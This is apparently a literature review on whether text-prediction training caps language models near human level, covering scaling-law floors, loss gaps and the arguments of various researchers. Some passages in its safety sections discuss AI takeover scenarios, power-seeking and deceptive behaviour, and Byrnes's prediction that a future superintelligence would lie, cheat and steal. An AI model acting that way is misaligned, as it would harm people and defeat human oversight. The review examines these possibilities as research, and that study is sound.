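People who accept all this can still disagree about whether a real text predictor will surpass the people whose writing it predicts. They disagree partly about how far current models are from the best possible prediction. If models are far from it, better prediction may still bring large gains in ability, but if they are close, the abilities they still lack must depend on very small differences in loss, as nost feared. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* suggested that models might get stuck far from the best possible prediction, because working out a writer's thoughts from the text resembles undoing a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

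It is also unclear how much of the improvement so far comes from learning facts. A model that lowers its loss by storing birthplaces and chemical formulas may soon know more than any person, but it needn't become better at solving problems. If it lowers its loss by reasoning better, though, it could go on to discover things that the people who wrote its training text didn't know.

Even where the text calls for reasoning, a model may have found a shortcut. Another commenter on the same essay imagined a program that had been given many lists of prime numbers and could continue one without any concept of a prime number. Such a program fails when the list goes beyond its examples, but a program that tests each number for divisors keeps working. A model that relies on shortcuts would probably stay close to what people have already written, while one that uses general procedures could go further.

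A model might also have abilities that don't appear in its text because it is writing as a character who lacks them. Conversely, some of the ability its text shows may come from reasoning steps it copies from people. In his exchange with Yudkowsky on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit distinguished between smart algorithms that a model discovers because they help it predict people and those it picks up because human text already reflects them. He expected GPT-4 to contain a mixture. If a model discovers more of its algorithms for itself, there is less reason to expect its abilities to stop at the level of the people who wrote its training text.

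Even if text prediction alone could not take a model past human level, later training might. *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance* argues that once a model is near human level at a task, and developers have a way to score better answers, further training quickly makes it better than people. If so, a limit on text predictors would only determine where the later training starts. But a scoring method can reward a better answer only if the model sometimes produces one, so the abilities a model gains from prediction may still matter.

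## The argument that learning from human text keeps a model near human level

Christiano and Kulveit doubted that real models would get close enough to perfect prediction for its difficulty to matter. A stronger sceptical view is that getting closer would not take a model beyond human level, because a model that matched the distribution of human text exactly would write human text, so training can at best produce a faithful copy.

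### What a perfect fit would produce

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that the web, the source of most training text, contains no superintelligent behaviour, so a model will not acquire any by approximating the distribution of web text better. People who expected otherwise had reasoned from prompts like "5 + 4 =", where a good predictor has to give the correct answer, 9, because it is also the most likely continuation. Millidge thought that better prediction at first brings a model closer to the truth, but that the model eventually lowers its loss by learning the finer details of what people get wrong.

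His main example is the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Even if a model had worked out the solution, writing it down would be a poor prediction, because the training text is full of remarks that nobody has solved the problem.

A cleverer prompt might imitate the opening of a textbook from 2050. But the model's prediction depends on where such an opening would appear on today's web. Millidge suggested discussions of prompting and some very strange forums, neither of which would go on to give the solution. If, for illustration, one continuation in a million did, singling it out would take about 20 bits of information in the prompt, since each bit can halve the number of candidates. For a real discovery, Millidge suspected, people might have to put in almost enough information to derive the answer themselves. They could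 instead draw a million samples and keep the right one, but only if they could recognize it. Instruction tuning doesn't remove the difficulty, because the model then predicts what the writer of the sample answers would say, and that writer doesn't know the solution either.

Millidge added that better prediction might make superintelligence less likely. Children learning English say "goed" for a while because they learn the past-tense rule before its exceptions. He suggested that a partly trained model might similarly generalize from human reasoning to something better, then lose that ability as it fitted the text more closely. He gave no example of a model that had done this.

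The comparison also suggests a limit to the argument. Children stop saying "goed" because the adults around them keep saying "went". Training can correct a model's overreach only where the text contradicts it. If no text addresses a question, the model's answer to that question doesn't affect the loss. The alignment prompt is a favorable example for Millidge's argument because people have written so much about not knowing the answer.

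The argument applies much less well to the earlier example of a paper's results section. Given the introduction and methods of an experiment that nobody has run, a perfect predictor would forecast the outcome without clever prompting, even if no person could. But it would forecast the *published* result. Journals accept positive findings more readily than negative ones, and a good predictor would learn that bias too, so its forecast could differ from what the experiment would actually find. This is the kind of difference between prediction and truth that Millidge had in mind.

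He also doubted that text contains enough information to identify its causes. Many hypotheses can fit the same data, especially when the data are noisy and come from many authors. In the earlier example of the unknown disease, two theories might both predict that a fever follows the cough, and differ only about a drug that no doctor has tried. A scientist can test the drug on patients, but a model in training has only the case histories. Even a perfect reasoner would have to divide its probability between the two theories, and more computation wouldn't help. This limit applies to human readers too, so it gives no reason to expect models to stop where people do.

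Text is evidence about the mental processes of the people who wrote it, and Millidge thought a model that recovered those processes might have general intelligence at the human level. It should also be able to derive new knowledge by combining what different people know, although he found current models surprisingly poor at this given how much text they were trained on. He thought models probably contain discoveries that nobody has extracted, and that researchers might reach some of them by examining a network's internal states instead of prompting it. In his view the ceiling also depends on the data, so prediction training on a huge collection of superintelligent writing could produce a superintelligent model, but nobody has such a collection.

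### Copying the mind instead of learning about the world

Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley, doubts that language models learn about the world in the way people do. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), he proposes that models acquire many functions of the human mind by observing the mind and copying it. He describes their training as an extremely indirect way of scanning human brains to build a crude copy of how people think. The other explanation he considers is that the mind may learn by a method similar to the one used to train models. The reasoning is that scientists tend to trust theories that are both simple and accurate, and this training method is simple yet reproduces many of the mind's functions.

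Levine uses this idea to explain why models that predict video have been disappointing. Video contains a great deal of information about the physical world, and researchers hoped that models would learn from it as people learn from experience, but so far the results have not matched those of language models. He argues that people have already turned their experience into concepts before they write, so a language model can copy the concepts without having the learning method that produced them. If he is right, such a model may be poorly equipped to form concepts that nobody has put into words.

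The failure of video models could have other causes. Most of the detail in a video, such as the movement of leaves, is of little use for a model to learn, yet it affects the loss. In a forum discussion of the essay, one participant said, as further evidence, that base models had reached a plateau at roughly human level, but gave no figures. Such a plateau, if it exists, would also fit nost's worry that each further gain in ability requires far more computation than the last.

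Another participant objected that a model of a human mind would not be enough to predict the training text. Predicting an ordinary social media post from a year in the future would require a better understanding of politics and economics than any person has. The model has to predict what people will experience, which is different from what they would expect. This uses Nardo's point about the universe writing the internet as an argument against the idea of a brain scan. It is a good objection to the claim that models learn *only* about minds, but it doesn't show how much else they have learned.

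In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the competent behaviour of today's language models comes largely from imitative learning, which he calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". He thinks competent behaviour in people comes entirely from reinforcement learning. In a related exchange, Byrnes compared a model with a smart woman, Alice, who hears Bob say something odd. Alice may learn to expect such remarks from Bob, but she won't necessarily make them herself, and she might ask him what he means. A model that has seen the remark in a certain context during training will produce it in that context.

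This qualifies the title of Yudkowsky's essay. Training does make the model a predictor, but sampling then makes it an imitator by using its predictions as its own words. The other participant in the exchange replied that models trained on miscellaneous computer code improve in all kinds of other contexts, which goes beyond repeating what they have seen. The participant added that people learn by imitation too.

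A researcher told Byrnes that a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, had analysed some data and reached conclusions that no human knew. Byrnes did not count this as a departure from the training data. By his standard, a result that an outsider can immediately understand is a new combination of familiar ideas. Anyone can imagine a furry pink microphone dropping into a stadium of rabbits, for example, because the parts of the scene are familiar. Linear algebra is different, because someone who doesn't know it needs days or weeks to absorb the ideas.

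Byrnes also points out that over thousands of years, billions of people invented language, science and industry without anyone giving them new training data. He strongly doubts that billions of language models could do the same if sealed in a data centre with no human help and no human text.

These standards are demanding. Many valuable scientific papers report results that colleagues understand on first reading, so a model could surpass every living scientist at such work without meeting Byrnes's condition. The thought experiment also tests more than the effects of imitation, because people's brains keep changing as they learn, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Byrnes does not think later training has changed the picture much. The topic list of the 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes that training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism,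 which means choosing actions by their results.

### Extrapolating beyond the smartest authors

If the training text has no superhuman authors, developers might still ask a model to imagine one. Roger Dearnaley considers how far this could go in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*. (FOOM is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it soon far surpasses people.) He argues that a larger model simulates people more accurately but doesn't make the simulated people smarter. An enormous model might portray someone with an IQ of 100 better than any novelist or actor, but its writing would still be the work of someone with an IQ of 100. He makes an exception for texts that groups of people write slowly, with many revisions, such as encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. A model could learn to produce these in a single pass. Dearnaley calls this ability superhuman and useful, but expects it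 to reach a limit.

The web contains a small amount of text by people with IQs of up to about 160. Dearnaley guesses that a model could probably extrapolate from it to an IQ of 180, maybe to 200 and perhaps to 220. Some effects of higher intelligence are easy to extrapolate, such as working faster, making fewer mistakes and knowing more words. It is harder to foresee which unsolved problems a smarter mind would solve and how its new abilities would work together. It is hardest to foresee what such a mind would achieve after growing up among equals, with teachers as clever as itself. Dearnaley points to films, in which writers of ordinary intelligence give their genius characters a very predictable set of mistakes.

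Even on the generous assumption that extrapolation works up to an IQ of 240, Dearnaley sees only one reasonable way to go further, which is to have the simulated people write a new internet and train the next model on it. He assumes that a model needs at least 2.4 times as many weights to simulate people with an IQ of 240 as to simulate someone with an IQ of 100. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which says that training text should grow in step with model size, it also needs 2.4 times as much text. Each word takes 2.4 times as much computation to write, so the total is 2.4 × 2.4, or nearly six times the computation needed to simulate the writing of the present internet, which developers got almost free. In general, making the writers k times smarter multiplies the computation by k². If available computation grows only k-fold from one round to the next, each round takes k times as long as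 the one before. Any real experiments that the simulated scientists needed would add to this.

The numbers give the argument little support. IQ scores rank people against one another, so a score of 240 doesn't mean 2.4 times the intelligence of a score of 100, and Dearnaley admits that he chose an uncertain figure for the growth of computing hardware because it gave an interesting result. The underlying point, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that a model that has to produce its own superhuman training text can't get it as easily as developers got human text. In a later note, Dearnaley made an exception for mathematics and perhaps programming, where computers can check the answers.

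### Hopes for safety

Several people who fear superintelligence hope that something like a ceiling near human level exists. Nadav Brandes makes a careful version of the case in *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, written when GPT-4 was new. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks.) He accepts that language models could in theory exceed human level, and claims only that their training pushes them to do so more weakly than reinforcement learning does. A program trained to predict human moves in chess or Go ends up weaker than one trained to win, and for AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to win, the human level "means absolutely nothing". Even if language models surpass people, Brandes expects their abilities to remain tied to human ones. He sees no reason for a model to learn a fact that nobody has ever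 known and that has no bearing on how people think.

He therefore proposed linking many calls to models of about GPT-4's strength instead of training stronger models. The intermediate steps would be in ordinary language, so people or other models could check them for dangerous plans. A commenter on *On the future of language models* was similarly hopeful, putting the probability at over 90% that a concerted effort could build safe systems of this type that automate nearly all human-level alignment research. Brandes warned that his approach would still be dangerous, and that training the models to plan ahead would be especially dangerous. A later commenter on his essay thought he had been somewhat wrong to expect that language models would not act as agents, because people had deliberately built systems around them to make them do so.

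Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reach a stronger conclusion that doesn't depend on a limit on intelligence. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that took control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well, so it would be very unlikely to do this.

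Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper rebuts arguments to the contrary. One of these, which they take from the AI researcher David Krueger, resembles Millidge's story about "goed". "Achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a model trained on the work of competent people might learn the simpler rule and follow it to extremes. They reply that even very careful human work is easy to tell apart from optimal planning, and that an advanced learner will probably make a small correction if it fits the data better, so they treat such corrections as a safeguard.

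In another argument, a model continues a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world, and ends up carrying out the plot. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of the story won't contain a plan that works in reality. Yudkowsky had also argued that a model able to simulate a person planning towards a goal must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter respond that the model needs only the somewhat lazy planning that humans do, and that working out a plan for a simulated person is different from carrying it out.

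Staying near human level makes an imitator safer but also limits its usefulness. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) compares an imitation learner with a cautious agent that consults a human mentor less and less often. The imitator should mostly act as the mentor would. The main argument for the cautious agent is that it may plausibly do much better than some mentors. Cohen and Hutter also contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. They consider these agents a serious danger because training makes them as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible.

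Human-like behavior may be less reassuring in a model that has far more power or speed than a person. A contributor to *Current ML systems, like LLMs, probably possess primitive agency at best* accepted that language models don't naturally scale to superintelligence, but thought the way to make them do so was fairly obvious. They feared the result because people deceive, flatter and seek power, and because the history of autocracy shows what happens when a human-like mind gets far more power than everyone else. One reply to Dearnaley's argument was that models no smarter than people might do theoretical research tens or hundreds of times faster, completing decades of work on AI and chip design in a year.

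Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, and thinks this is mainly because they imitate people. This doesn't reassure him much, because he expects a different kind of AI to replace them, one that learns much as brains do and doesn't imitate people at all. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that such a superintelligence would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefited from doing so.

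### What the text implies beyond what its authors knew

The best-known reply to the idea of a ceiling is the essay *Simulators* by janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. janus argued that what a model can learn from its training text is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", rather than by the most capable person in the text. Here "their" refers to all the recorded examples together.

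A model could have reason to learn a fact that nobody knows if the fact affects what people record. By 1601 Tycho Brahe had recorded decades of observations of the planets. Johannes Kepler used them to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse, and published the result in 1609. A model trained only on texts from before 1601 could have predicted Brahe's tables better by finding the ellipse, although no author in its training text knew about it. Brandes's rule implies that the model would have had no reason to learn this, because the rule does not account for unknown facts that affect written records.

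Millidge granted that janus might be right about what a model can learn, but doubted that this leads directly to superintelligence. The model in the example might use the ellipse to fill in planetary positions and still, when asked how planets move, answer as an astronomer of 1600 would. A participant in the discussion of Levine's essay suggested that developers could get around this by having the model predict text that it generates itself. A model that knew its own knowledge was superhuman might then predict either answers that use that knowledge or the usual human answers, and either prediction would be self-fulfilling.

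A more technical reply concerns the phrase "approximating a distribution", which makes learning sound like copying. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi and colleagues examine the common assumption that "likelihood modeling is merely distribution matching", where likelihood modelling means training by the loss described earlier. They trace the assumption's appeal to theories of information that assume an observer with unlimited computation. Such an observer could find the program that produced the data, run it and have nothing further to learn. Real learners can't do that, so the paper divides the information in data into the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn, called epiplexity, and the part that looks random to that observer, called time-bounded entropy.

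A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know its starting value. Its output therefore has a lot of time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity. The same applies to the hashes in Yudkowsky's list, which are effectively random to any real model.

In other cases, a limited observer needs a more complex program than the one that made the data. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, and the rules fit in a few lines. Suppose a model is given a starting grid and has to predict the grid 1,000 steps later, but can compute only ten steps, so it can't just run the rules. It can still do better than chance by learning things that the program behind the data doesn't contain, such as which shapes stay still, which ones blink, and that a shape called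 a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

Kulveit raised the case of a language model that lacks the compute to retrace a writer's long deliberation. Such a model may similarly predict the text better with concepts that the writer never used. If so, training need not produce a crude copy of a human mind, even when humans wrote all the text.

However, a more complex program isn't necessarily more intelligent. A model that lacks the compute to run a cellular automaton's rules can use a catalogue of gliders instead, but an observer who could run the rules wouldn't need the catalogue. The argument also doesn't change what a well-fitted model writes, since its samples still follow the distribution of the text. It is a stronger reply to Levine's picture of what models learn than to Millidge's claim about what they will output.

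## How far trained models are from the best possible prediction

Nobody can directly measure the divergence between a model and human text, because nobody knows how likely people were to write each word. But researchers can measure a model's total loss, which falls as models grow. They fit a curve to these losses and extend it to an infinitely large model trained on an infinite amount of text. The level at which the curve flattens is their estimate of the loss of the best possible prediction, and they estimate the gap by subtracting that level from a model's loss.

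### The scaling law and its constants

The best-known curve comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss in nats per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The fraction A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N weights, which would remain even with unlimited text. The fraction B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. As N and D grow, both fractions shrink towards zero and L approaches the floor, E. A and B scale the two fractions, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink. With α = 0.34, for example, doubling the number of weights reduces A/N^α by 21%.

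To test the law, the researchers built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Since 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,868, and 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,517, the gap above the floor is

406.4/4,868 + 410.7/2,517 = 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 0.247 nats per token

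Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.94, and about 13% of that is above the floor, which is the loss of the best possible predictor. At that loss, Chinchilla would give the true token, on (geometric) average, 78% of the probability that a predictor at the floor would give it.

Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, checked the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of about 240 runs from the colours of the points in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For the same model and the same amount of text, the gap is now

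482.01/5,915 + 2085.43/27,737 = 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 0.157 nats per token

Part of the difference comes from rounding. The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical training run. The unrounded constants give a gap of 0.227. Most of the remaining difference arose because the original fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants, as the paper's researchers confirmed. The two published laws differ by only 2% in the total loss they predict for Chinchilla, but the second gives a gap more than a third smaller. The training runs therefore determine the total fairly well, but not how it divides into floor and gap.

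### How firmly the runs fix the floor

Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of their gap. They also left out five unusual runs, in which large models had seen very little text. When they put those runs back, E rose to 1.89. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* fitted the formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, a collection of web pages, with α and β set equal. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports constants that imply a floor of 1.87. Each fit gives a different answer for a model of Chinchilla's size:

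| Fit | Floor (nats per token) | Gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded constants | 1.69 | 0.25 |
| The same fit, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without the five runs | 1.82 | 0.16 |
| The same refit, with the five runs | 1.89 | 0.12 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, web pages only | 1.87 | 0.16 |

All of these calculations extend the curve well past its data, because Chinchilla has about four times as many weights as the largest model in the fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied how far such extensions can go wrong. They took four published sets of training runs, applied the standard fitting method, and searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. Depending on the set, reaching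 the same loss took 14 to 146 times as much computation on the most pessimistic curve as on the most optimistic one. Some of this spread exists because the standard method doesn't find the best fit. But on artificial data, even two curves within 1% of the best fit differed by a factor of 75.

Fitting a different formula to the same data can also change the estimated floor. An earlier law, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), has no floor. It described the training runs of its time well, but taken literally, it predicts that the loss of a large enough model falls to zero, which would require people to be perfectly predictable. *Skaling* (2026) combines the size and data penalties in a different way, and on one large collection of runs it roughly halves the error of the Chinchilla formula for models within the range of the fit.

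None of this has stopped developers from successfully using the law for years to divide a budget between model size and training text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the recommended split against various changes to the method and confirmed it. Developers haven't needed a very precise estimate of the floor, E, because adding the same constant to every predicted loss doesn't change which combination of N and D has the lowest loss.

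### Why the floor is not the entropy of text

Even if we knew E precisely, we would not know the entropy of text. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats E as exactly the loss of an ideal predictor. That argument rightly starts from the fact that every model's loss is the entropy plus a divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones. But the loss curve levels off at the entropy only if this divergence disappears as models and training sets grow. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) states this condition explicitly, deriving the result for the case in which training makes the model's probabilities converge to the true ones.

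E isn't guaranteed to measure only the real randomness in text. No model in the fit could reverse the hashes in Yudkowsky's list, so large and small models had the same loss on such text. Because this part of the loss doesn't shrink as N or D grows, it is included in E along with the real randomness. The same is true of any pattern that every model in the fit missed, including patterns that a model a thousand times larger would learn. If such a model learned many of them, its loss would drop below E, the supposed floor.

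*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains why there is no general way to find the true entropy of a text. The digits 9821480865… come from far past the decimal point in π, so their true entropy is zero. They look random, though, and an observer who doesn't recognize them will estimate their entropy at 2.3 nats per digit, the value for a fair ten-sided die. Someone can prove that such an estimate is too high by predicting the text better, but no general method can prove that further improvement is impossible.

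E is therefore closer to the time-bounded entropy of *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, which counts whatever looks random to an observer with limited computation. It also depends on what the researchers trained, and on what:

- The text matters. Chinchilla's training mixture was 55% web pages and 30% books, with smaller amounts of news, computer code and encyclopedia articles. A mixture with more code would have a different floor.
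- The amount of context matters. Seeing more of the preceding text never raises the entropy of the next token, so a model that can look back over a whole novel has a lower possible loss than one that sees only the last page.
- The architecture may matter. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) shows that in theory a network able to express more kinds of computation could have a lower floor. Its experiments compared standard networks with a more expressive design, and found no clear evidence of a difference, although the estimates of the floor were imprecise.

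If the curve levels off at E, the entropy can't be higher than E, so a model's true divergence is at least as large as its measured gap and could be much larger. A model could close the whole gap of 0.16 nats and still miss every pattern that its predecessors missed. The small gap is therefore poor evidence that models have learned nearly everything there is to learn from text. It is also no evidence that they have a lot left to learn, because most of E could be real randomness.

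### How soon a perfect judge would notice

A gap of 0.16 nats is hard to interpret by itself. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out Epoch AI's "direct approach", which converts the gap into a length of text. In this approach, a judge reads one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote the text. The judge starts with even odds and knows exactly how likely each token is under both hypotheses. If people are twice as likely as the model to write the next token, the odds of a human author double.

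On human text, the logarithm of this ratio averages out to the divergence between the model and people. If we take the gap as the divergence, each token adds the gap to the logarithm of the odds, and the judge needs roughly

number of tokens = ln(desired odds) / gap

To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge has to accumulate ln 100, or 4.61 nats, of evidence. This takes about 19 tokens with a gap of 0.247 nats per token and about 29 with a gap of 0.157. Halving the gap doubles the number of tokens needed. These figures are averages, and in a single test the odds rise and fall before they cross the threshold.

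Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to estimate how much computation would be enough to train a model that performs at human level. They reasoned that if an expert needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from a grandmaster, and most games are shorter than that, the program probably plays at least as well as a grandmaster. Similarly, a model whose scientific papers experts can't tell from real ones must be able to do much of what scientists do. But a model can also match human performance without imitating humans, as when a program plays Go brilliantly in a style that no human would use, so the method gives an upper limit on the computation required.

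Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called Epoch's approach elegant and identified two key assumptions: that being indistinguishable from an expert is enough for human-level performance, and that models will keep improving as the scaling laws predict. Converting the gap between a model and the best possible prediction into a number of tokens requires further assumptions, most of them doubtful.

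No human expert has the perfect judge's knowledge, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that an expert accumulates evidence more slowly by some constant factor. They had not measured this factor, so they asked their colleagues at Epoch, who put it between about 10 and 290, with a median of 53. At the median, the perfect judge's 19 and 29 tokens become roughly 1,000 and 1,560 for the expert. Liu made a rough estimate from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players were right 60–70% of the time after reading some 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared this with the gap that the scaling law predicts for GPT-4 and got a factor of 5 to 14. But the game used several models, and their developers had not published the loss curves or training compute.

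A judge with unlimited computation would need less text than the formula gives. It could notice that a hash in the text doesn't match its phrase, or that a claimed proof fails, even if these errors count as unavoidable under the scaling law. If E is well above the entropy, 19 and 29 tokens are overestimates for this judge.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts human text, but a judge trying to detect the model relies on evidence from the text the model writes. Liu assumes that the two quantities are close when the model is close to human, though they can still differ considerably. Suppose that at some point in a text people use an odd word once in 10,000 cases and the model uses it once in 100, with its other probabilities in the right proportions. This fault adds 0.0095 nats to the model's loss on human text. It gives a judge reading the model's own text 0.036 nats of evidence on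 average, nearly four times as much. A model that rarely does something no person would do can therefore have a low loss and still be detectable.

The formula also assumes that the statistical properties of language stay the same throughout a text, which Barnett and Besiroglu admit isn't true. A novel generated by a model might read convincingly for a hundred pages and then contradict its own plot, and an average gap per token doesn't describe that kind of evidence.

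The method's forecasts vary widely with the exponents in the scaling law. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, 100 times as much computation only doubles the length of text the judge needs to recognize a model's writing. Liu assumed that human judges are ten times slower than a perfect one and that GPT-4 could pass for human over about 150 words. On those assumptions, a scientific paper of 4,000 words would require 2 billion times GPT-4's computation, which would cost 200 years of world economic output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. With the exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, however, the same 27-fold increase in length takes only about 100 million times the computation. Neither figure can be used to predict when a model could write a good paper, since readers might recognize the work as a machine's and still find it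 correct.

Barnett and Besiroglu called their forecast highly speculative. Their first calculation gave a noticeable probability that past training runs had already used enough computation for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world economy. They had to correct the calculation because no such AI had arrived. The page for Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an online version of the forecast, warns that its outputs are not the considered views of the people who built it.

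Reaching the floor, E, would take infinite computation, so Barnett also had to explain how a model could ever reach human level. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* places human-level performance slightly above E. That is reasonable for a method that defines success as passing for human. But it doesn't help answer whether models have a human ceiling, because a model can differ from the people whose text it predicts by being either better or worse than they are.

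### Newer measurements

Losses per token are hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), for example, measured an average loss of 2.56 nats per token, well above Chinchilla's predicted 1.94, but with different texts and a different model. Researchers therefore often convert losses to bits per character or per byte, which are nearly the same for English. Shannon used a guessing game in 1951 to estimate an entropy of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Liu lists later estimates, including an upper limit of 0.86 from the best compression of a large sample of Wikipedia. Liu also calculates that Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 nats per token is about 0.54 bits per character.

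Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate an even lower floor of 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits), with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. They tested 77 publicly available models or training stages on web pages collected in August 2026, so few of the models could have seen the text in training. Their estimate does not directly correct the Chinchilla figure, because the texts differ.

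The range matters more than the central value because its width, 0.33 nats per token, is larger than Chinchilla's entire gap under any of the fits above. That width is based on Liu's figure of about 4.5 bytes per token for an older OpenAI tokenizer.

The gap may also depend on the length of the text. Shannon thought the entropy per character stopped falling after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) uses language models to find structure over much longer distances, and reports that models learn this structure only gradually during training. A model can therefore be close to the best possible prediction on a paragraph and further from it on a book.

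Outsiders can't use the scaling law to estimate the gap for the most capable commercial models, because they lack the necessary figures. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues could still publish the sizes and training token counts of leading models from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) reports that by December 2024 the leading laboratories no longer released such details. Erdil had to guess the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o from its price and speed. The resulting estimate was about 200 billion weights, which could be wrong by a factor of two.

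Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. With these figures, the formula gives a gap from the best possible prediction of 0.13 nats per token using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, or 0.08 using the refit. Both estimates assume that constants fitted to DeepMind's training text also apply to Meta's. Such estimates would be even less reliable for models that learn from a larger model's output or from synthetic text, as Erdil thought many did, because their loss on that training data is a poor measure of how well they predict human writing.

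### What would settle the size of the gap

Developers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing their base models' loss per byte on an agreed collection of text written after training ended. If they also published the number of weights and training tokens, researchers could estimate the loss floor from far larger models than Hoffmann and colleagues had. Researchers could also report every floor that fits the data about equally well, as Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend for predictions, instead of a single number.

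Disagreement between models gives a lower limit on the gap without an estimate of E. If two equally good models give different probabilities for the same token, they can't both be right. Averaging their predictions usually produces a lower loss than either has alone, and since no predictor can have a loss below the entropy, the gap must be at least as large as the improvement. In 72 such comparisons, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the improvement shrinks as models grow, but more slowly than their estimate of the rest of the gap, so averaging recovers a growing share of the gap. The method can't detect errors that all the models share, as when two models can't predict a hash and give the same probabilities for its characters.

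To detect errors that all the models share, researchers need text whose entropy they already know. They could write a program that produces puzzles of graded difficulty, mix the puzzles into ordinary training text, and see which ones the largest models still predict no better than chance. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for another purpose in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They added new tasks to the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. An experiment with graded puzzles would show how much learnable structure researchers mistake for randomness when they fit a curve, at least for the kinds of structure in the puzzles.

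Experiments could also measure how much slower a human judge is than a perfect one. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to identify its source quickly and with well-calibrated confidence. Liu pointed out that nobody can calculate the perfect judge's performance when one of the sources is human. He suggested having people distinguish between two language models instead, because the experimenters would know both models' probabilities exactly.

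These experiments could show that models are further from perfect prediction than the scaling laws suggest. The most direct evidence would be a new model with a loss clearly below the previously estimated floor, on the same text and with the same context. The experiments could not prove that a model is close to perfect, because the entropy of ordinary text might always be lower than anyone has shown.

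## How much of a model's progress is memorized fact

Storing more facts needn't make a model better at solving problems, so it matters how much of the improvement in prediction comes from memorization.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in a July 2024 comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that models are so large because developers are "asking them to memorize the internet". The models can even recite the SHA hashes of common numbers. Karpathy thought that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, so a model has to absorb both. He expected models to help rewrite the data until even a model of GPT-2's size could become very capable by 2024 standards, though it might forget some chemistry.

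This view implies that a large model uses many of its parameters (weights) to store facts it doesn't need for reasoning. To check this, we first need to know how much a parameter can store.

### Measuring capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. A program gave each person a random name, birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, then put these details into randomly chosen sentence templates. The details other than the name have about 2 × 10^14 possible combinations. The base-2 logarithm of this number is 47.6, so these details contain 47.6 bits per person.

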